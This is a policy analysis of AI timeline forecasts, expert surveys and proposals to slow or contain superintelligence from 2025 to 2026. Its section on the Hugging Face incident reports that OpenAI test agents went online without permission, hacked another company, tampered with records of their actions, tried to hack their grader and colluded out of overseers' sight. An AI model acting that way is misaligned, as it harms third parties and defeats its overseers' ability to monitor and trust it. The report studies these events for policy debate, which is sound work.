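The plan for gradual steps is sensible, but the claim that understanding would produce agreement is mostly a hope. A leader could be convinced of the danger and still expect the other side to cheat. The reply about authoritarianism also persuades only people who already think superintelligence is a real possibility, because the treaty would certainly require surveillance, whereas the concentration of power used to justify it might never happen. Other forecasters have nonetheless taken up the idea of a bargain between the two powers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes a later proposal from the AI 2027 team for a US–Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

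### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence can begin without a treaty, which is an advantage for anyone who expects superintelligence around 2030. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

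The argument is that rivals would fear a country that alone had superintelligence, because it might develop weapons no one could resist and might even be able to neutralize other countries' nuclear arsenals. They would not trust a promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would threaten to wreck the project before it was finished. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such attacks feasible because the largest data centers are hard to hide underground, most AI laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

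Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to strike back after an attack, whereas a state that practiced MAIM would strike first to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore need a red line, an activity that would justify sabotage. Their main example is a large group of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. They want states to discuss the line in advance and to respond in small steps, so that a rival has time to back down.

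MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) contains the most thorough criticism. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. Foreign governments would also struggle to see what was happening inside a laboratory. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to allow inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Sabotage might also only cause delay, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of its potential targets. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both have continued more slowly.

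A RAND researcher goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, especially if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was imminent. It also warns that if companies protected their projects well against hackers, missiles might be the only threat left.

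Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the step from automated research to superintelligence would take months or years, leaving time to intervene. They say the danger of war comes from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts their plan.

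The power grid is a poor comparison, because everyone would notice a blackout, while an automated research project could look like any other busy data center. MAIM's proponents largely concede that it would only delay superintelligence, but they argue that it would still be useful, and they hope it will hold for some years until states can set up proper verification. In that case MAIM is a violent way to slow AI development, and states would still have to negotiate a treaty in the time it gained.

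Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised a different objection, that neither the United States nor China may ever gain a decisive lead because they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. Here, too, the case depends more on how suddenly superintelligence arrives than on when it does.

### What governments did

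President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later he replaced it with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention superintelligence, and it neither makes nor disputes any forecast.

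At the next international summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But he added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025).

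In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with a quotation from Trump saying that AI could "reshape the global balance of power" and that America must therefore achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had also started from the balance of power, but warned that an attempt at dominance would invite sabotage. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan as a strategy for a race with China. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, the plan's goals were not binding, but it directed federal agencies to remove regulations that might slow AI down.

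The US government did not become more cautious in 2025, even as forecasts moved nearer and the heads of leading companies talked about 2026 and 2027. Vance had read *AI 2027* and its warning about a race with China. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him about a pause, he did not dismiss the idea but worried that it would put America at a disadvantage against China. Two months later the administration published its plan to win the AI race.

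This is an imperfect test of the forecasts' effect, because a new president with different views on regulation had taken office and revoked Biden's order before *AI 2027* appeared. The government might have moved just as fast without the early forecasts. But the forecasts clearly did not make it cautious, and the views of Buchanan and Sullivan suggest that the reason was not limited to one party. A government that expects a decisive technology soon, and expects its rival to pursue it, can easily conclude that it should hurry.

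Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave other reasons for rejecting controls at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a year after Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control in the name of safety could lead to tyranny, which Scher and colleagues see as a danger of an unrestricted race. Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, he described slow adoption as the main obstacle to AI's benefits. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades.

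Kratsios's choice of slow adoption as the main problem suggests that he did not expect superintelligence within two years. The speech is weak evidence of what the administration privately expected, though, because he had come to New Delhi partly to sell American technology. He did want national laws to protect children, workers and intellectual property, but those protections have little to do with superintelligence.

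The United States did sign the summit's declaration, along with China, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* notes that the declaration was not binding. AFP reported, in an article carried by TheNigeriaLawyer, that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced a new panel of experts on AI the day Kratsios spoke.

The export policy in Kratsios's speech may matter more for containment than his rejection of global governance. He praised Trump for repealing Biden's limits on AI exports and announced government support to help other countries buy American AI systems. American companies would build large data centers abroad, which their owners would control. Scher and colleagues had warned three months earlier that the more widely AI chips spread, the harder it would be to find and monitor them all.

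## January to July 2026: what expert panels and surveys said

In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders estimated a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2033. In April and May, a broader panel of experts gave the same odds for 2050. Neither group's definition of AGI amounted to superintelligence, and the difference between their definitions probably explains only a small part of the gap.

### An AGI date that depends on a vote

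The broader panel was LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in the summer of 2025. Its eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Dilmegani reports in *AGI/Singularity* that the respondents included 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public.

To count as AGI, an AI system had to be commercially available, so one that a company kept to itself would not qualify. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues) on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Unlike HLMI, this definition leaves out physical work such as plumbing and building.

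The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave it an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

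So 2050 is not quite the date for even odds. If we include the 20 percent of futures in which the panel never agrees, the chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 50% = 40%.

To reach 50 percent overall, the conditional figure has to be 62.5 percent, and a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gets there in 2057 or 2058. The chance by the end of 2036 comes out below 20 percent. (This is rough, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

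The wording is better than in the earlier LEAP question that titotal criticized, because this time the institute asked for a probability and reported one. But panelists still have to predict when their colleagues will accept that AGI has arrived, as well as when it will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and another four years of argument before most of the panel accepts it, should answer 2044. Nobody knows how much of this expected delay the 2050 figure includes.

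The survey also repeated a question from the summer of 2025, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. These are the average levels for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
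| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts' forecasts hardly changed, with levels 9 and 10 now given a combined 35 percent, up from 32 percent. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their old answer, while 15 percent moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down by more than one. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, though from a lower starting point. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. These results don't show whether the panel's expected date for AGI had changed.

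Panelists also forecast METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, this time at an 80 percent success rate. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups' medians lay between 3 and 3.5 hours, about twice the record when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

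Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond that. AI would reach that length in early 2027 at a doubling every seven months, or in the autumn of 2026 at a doubling every four months. METR calculated those rates for a 50 percent success rate, so they may not carry over exactly. Even so, the experts' date of 2030 makes sense only if they expected a sharp slowdown, and some may not have done this calculation.

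### What the panel expected from faster progress

In its next two surveys, LEAP asked what would follow if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid, using scenarios much like those in its 2025 question. Neither survey gave new dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June survey, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the June and July one. A catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

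| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is the usual argument for pacing. But the benefits are also large and grow with speed. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the extra risk to any one person would be 0.8 percentage points, and many Americans might accept that in return for ten more years of life.

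On these figures, the case for slowing down depends on disasters far worse than the survey's threshold, such as extinction, and on whether a delay would only postpone the benefits. The figures also don't prove that slowing AI would reduce the risk, since a world where AI advances slowly because the problems are hard may be quite different from one where governments hold it back.

The May and June survey also asked about a form of containment. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

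Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which they saw as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict, and to the new powers that European authorities would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a late one thought that companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. Neither group's reasons had much to do with when superintelligence would arrive.

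### Safety leaders who nearly agree on the date

The 59 safety leaders answered in February, before a small summit for people who work on threats to human survival. In their survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the surveys of researchers, this automation only had to be feasible. The safety leaders' median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, and 73 percent gave 2035 or earlier. The latest date was 2045, five years before the LEAP experts' median.

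Several respondents said that including physical work had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years. LEAP left physical work out, which should make its AGI date earlier. But its definition was stricter in other ways, since it covered every non-physical occupation and set a high standard of performance. These differences are unlikely to explain the 17-year gap, and who was surveyed probably matters more.

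AI safety attracts people who already expect AGI soon. Those who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit. Critics of the survey also complained that the organizers had invited mostly one like-minded circle and given attendees memos by its prominent members to read. The organizers accepted the criticism of the invitations, but replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading much.

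The same selection affects the estimates of risk. The median safety leader gave a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, compared with 5 percent for similar questions in the 2023 survey of researchers. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Some of that range comes from different readings of "disempowerment", which a few respondents did not apply to a future where AI rules but human values survive. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 percent. The selection may also have lowered the estimates somewhat, since critics thought the summit might have too few people who campaign for a pause, and those campaigners would presumably have given higher figures.

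Half of the leaders' dates fell between 2031 and 2036. The researchers of 2023 disagreed far more, as Adamczewski's merged forecast showed. The leaders could roughly agree on a middle date and still each be very unsure when superintelligence would arrive. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, well known for his early dates, gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, but his estimate did not reach 90 percent until 2195.

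Even in this group, expecting an early date did not necessarily mean supporting containment. Leaders who gave earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Those whose date was 2032 or earlier leaned toward spending more on preventing an AI takeover, while the rest leaned toward spending less. Respondents agreed most about the danger of people using AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort to counter it. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to be a separate category.

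### Why researchers rarely mention extinction

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the University College London survey that AI Impacts had criticized. They wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and used 4,260 of the responses. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who began the survey. AI Impacts quoted 4 percent, which matches the share of people contacted whose responses were used.

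They object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction because doing so implies that researchers have special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Instead, they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

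That figure depends on how finely they divided the answers, and Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". Alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) are separate categories. Adding them brings the total to at most 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use. The total may be lower, because an answer could go into as many as three categories. Even at 10.4 percent, about nine in ten researchers wrote about something else.

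In the 2023 survey, by contrast, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave some version of an AI catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. Respondents to both surveys could have been sincere. People answer an open question with whatever is already on their mind, which is usually something near, likely and familiar from work. They may not think of extinction until a survey asks them how likely it is. Similarly, a smoker may believe there is a high chance that smoking will kill them and still say "money" when asked what worries them.

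The two answers are still in some tension. Five percent of humanity is about 400 million people, and someone who weighed harms by expected size would struggle to rank misinformation above that. Either people don't weigh their worries this way, which seems likely, or they don't fully believe the number they wrote down. The probabilities are more relevant to a government deciding whether to take precautions, though they are poor estimates. The open question better indicates whether ordinary researchers will campaign for containment, and in 2024 few seemed likely to.

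O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology. But 51 percent of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, and respondents could consider it inevitable but still far away. In another survey they cite, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which suggests that many thought it would require a new idea.

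Five percent of respondents who called AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Washington, too, people who believed AGI was coming tended to be more enthusiastic about developing AI quickly.

O'Donovan and colleagues admit that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The fieldwork was nearly two years old when the paper appeared, so it can't show how researchers reacted to the AI of 2025 and 2026.

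### Foreign policy experts expect no common rules

On July 30, 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published the main results of a survey of foreign policy experts. The people surveyed are closer to government than most AI researchers. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses from April 30 to June 16, mainly from CFR's members and partner institutes. Among those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older.

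Respondents placed the international governance of AI in 2035 on a scale from complete fragmentation, where each major country has its own rules, to common rules with enforcement. More than 80 percent chose the fragmented half. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need countries to agree quickly on common rules and enforce them. If a binding agreement did emerge, the largest group of respondents thought it would result from a deal between the United States and China.

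Respondents split over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI by then. Forty-six percent expected two or three, or close to that, and 54 percent leaned toward dozens, with few answers in the middle. This matters for any treaty based on counting chips, since inspectors can watch three developers much more easily than fifty. Brandt and Segal suggest that one side expects progress to keep requiring more computing power, while the other expects it to become cheap. Answers also differed by age. Sixty-one percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over.

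CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asked respondents to rate how much each of seven events would change their estimates if it happened within three years. Respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and that a binding treaty would too. They did not say how likely either event was, although CFR's summary says that more than 70 percent of them see an accident as the likeliest trigger for change.

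LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together, these imply about a 31 percent chance by 2035. If both groups of experts are right, there is a fair chance that an accident will do more to bring about common rules on AI than any forecast has. The questionnaire listed seven events, including a war, mass protests and the nationalization of a laboratory, but not the arrival of AGI, and it did not ask for a date.

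### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

None of these groups can prove its skill at predicting AGI, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people, most of them readers of its newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was above 10 percent. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

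| Subject | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
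| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from cybersecurity. They were a little easier to make than they look, because while the survey was still open OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model that had already raised the mathematics score to 24 percent. On revenue, even these enthusiasts guessed barely half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting point, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, at the top of the growth rates many of them assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

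By contrast, they overestimated public concern. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list of national problems in 2025, but that did not happen. This may be the most important error in the table for containment, because it means that rapid progress did not alarm voters that year in the way that was supposed to lead them to demand controls.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that a naive reading of the forecasters' roughly accurate benchmark predictions would put the world on track for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2030. The reading is naive because forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well as those who expected it sooner. People with different timelines can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th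 and 41st of 413, although the ranking names only those who agreed to be named.

LEAP's experts were less accurate in forecasting AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a very hard programming test. In late 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The gain in ability was smaller than the jump in the score suggests, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33 percent about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

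The institute had also found earlier that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate. These results are a reason to suspect that LEAP's 2050 forecast is somewhat late, but a weaker one than it may appear, because a panel can be too cautious about test scores and still be right that AI will need much longer to do every desk job.

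In the table below, the LEAP years assume that AGI arrives, in the panel's opinion, before 2100.

| Group | Date asked | What they were asked about | Median year | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 | 421 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles | 2033 | 59 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | 52 |
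| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | 205 |
| AI researchers (University College London) | June–July 2024 | Whether AGI, undefined, is inevitable | Not asked | 4,260 |
| Foreign policy experts (CFR) | April–June 2026 | Frontier AI and its governance in 2035 | Not asked | 362 |

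## July to October 2026: laboratory staff and chief executives ask for a slower pace

On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Nine weeks later, on the same Saturday, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all said that AI development should slow down or backed an essay that said so. The July plan relied on a forecast, but by September many people who wanted a slower pace could also cite an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

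### Superintelligence ten years late

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, like its predecessor, but it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. The proposal depends more openly on a date for superintelligence than any other from these months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that the trends put superintelligence only a few years away.

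The plan centers on a deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with checks that each side can trust. Companies in several countries would keep improving their systems, but slowly and in view of one another. According to Axios' *First look*, they would have to disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that outsiders could check their safety work. Thomas Larsen, another author, said the plan would spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year. That would give researchers more time to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

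This is much looser than the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted. Rodriguez and Cox note that even in the slower world of *AI 2040*, economic growth roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan might prevent a catastrophe, but it would not save many jobs.

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as forecast, the United States and China had about three and a half years from July 2026 to reach a deal. Kokotajlo knew a quick agreement was unlikely, but he told Axios it was still worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen."

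### Staff ask for a brake

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in late July. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools ready in case society needed "the option to buy time".

Their reason was an undated forecast. The leading companies, they wrote, "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They admitted that nobody could say how much progress would accelerate. They said they were turning to a government because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

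An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and by September there were 1,386. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Anthropic's chief science officer and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement was therefore more a request from some company leaders for help with their competitors than a revolt against management.

Some signatories added personal comments that went further than the joint text. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the companies were "very close" to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, which is nearly the definition of superintelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted an actual slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate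 before the government became involved. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock".

These people had seen systems that outsiders had not, so their surprise is some evidence. Saying that their employers are about to automate research also makes those employers look good, but companies don't usually advertise by asking for ways to restrain them. The statement is stronger evidence that many insiders took a near date seriously than that the date was right.

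### The Hugging Face incident

An incident that the joint statement does not mention soon dominated the debate. OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work independently. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

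METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, independently investigated the incident, and Chan and colleagues draw on their findings. According to that account and Amodei's later essay, the investigation found that agents cooperated across tests that should have been separate, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. It also found that some agents sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had also co-written *AI 2040*, so the same small group of people was producing both the forecasts and the analysis of the incident.

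In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that the company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. He reports that many people became far more alarmed, and thinks they were right to, given what they had believed about supervision at the leading companies.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The incident supported one premise of the case for containment, that companies do not know how to control what they build. Earlier examples of this had been much milder. The incident was not evidence that superintelligence was near, since the agents were trying to do well on a test and were plainly not better than people at everything.

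Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. In late September, Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would find problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm, and a category this broad must include many trivial cases. The total is therefore a better guide to how much there is to supervise than to how dangerous any one model is.

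### A resignation and an estimate

Around September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, published a series of posts that spread widely. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Coxon warned AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon thus left partly because of this forecast and partly because of the companies' conduct. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

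Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, then personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at above 10 percent. The same newsletter reports that Hubinger considered the models that existed then low-risk, so the estimate must depend on AI that had not yet been built.

An estimate like this contains a hidden timeline. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence, if it comes, has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone soon afterwards, and that weaker AI has none. To reach 10 percent within a decade, they must give superintelligence at least a 40 percent chance of arriving in that time, because

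40% × 25% = 10%.

If someone puts the danger at 50 percent, a 20 percent chance of arrival is enough to reach Hubinger's figure. The figure alone is not enough to tell which combination produced it. Someone who expects superintelligence after 2050 could reach that figure only if they feared weaker systems.

The median LEAP expert had given a lesser catastrophe only a 5 percent chance by 2050, even with rapid progress, which is far below Hubinger's figure. Hubinger's job does not make the higher figure correct. But the public paid far more attention to a safety researcher who had resigned and another who largely shared the fear than it ever had to surveys. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with bringing the subject to public attention that week.

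### Amodei's essay

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared on September 12, four days after Coxon's posts. He gives two reasons for slowing down, the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face incident. He writes that since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He told CBS News that such growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

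His most specific prediction combines the two reasons. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of the essay (between March and September 2027), a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and grow as AI became more powerful.

This forecast describes a particular disaster, which AI could cause well short of superintelligence. It combines the behavior investigators had already seen with the capability Amodei expected. Its weak point is the assumption that the behavior will stay about as bad while the capability grows. After such a public failure, companies had strong reasons to separate their agents properly and watch them more closely. But OpenAI had missed the message board for months, and a more capable swarm would presumably hide better. The prediction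 will also be hard to evaluate, since an uneventful 2027 would not prove that a takeover had been impossible.

Amodei does not propose to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three parts:

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading company | Give outsiders such as METR lasting, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models |
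| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Seek wider agreements, as far as they can verify them |

Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators. This was a real concession, because until then the company had decided what outsiders would learn. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". But embedding evaluators does not slow development, which depends on the other two steps, and those need rivals and governments to agree. Amodei notes that some coordination among companies raises legal problems, presumably because competition law restricts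 deals between rivals to hold back their products.

He also says he did not want a pause in 2023 because the models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 a "gold mine" for such research and says an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

The argument is good for laboratory research, but it leaves out that governments can also use the time, as Bengio had stressed to the US Senate in 2023. Legislators can draft an inspection system without a dangerous model to study. If governments had spent those three years on such a system, Amodei's plan would have been much easier to carry out.

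### How much time the lead over China buys

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, or else projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticizes this passage. Amodei argues that Chinese developers would run the same risks with less care and that, if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-guided drones.

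Scher and colleagues had put the American lead at about six months in 2025. If that was still roughly right, American companies could gain only half a year by slowing down together, less than the one or two years Amodei hoped for. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the same day for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would help lengthen the lead but might make an agreement harder to reach.

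Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" means. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots and AI in more of its factories. Military power also depends on minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains, so a small advantage on a model benchmark doesn't produce drones. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control but treats them as obedient weapons when he writes about China. An overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to act over Taiwan or against the American AI effort before the gap became permanent.

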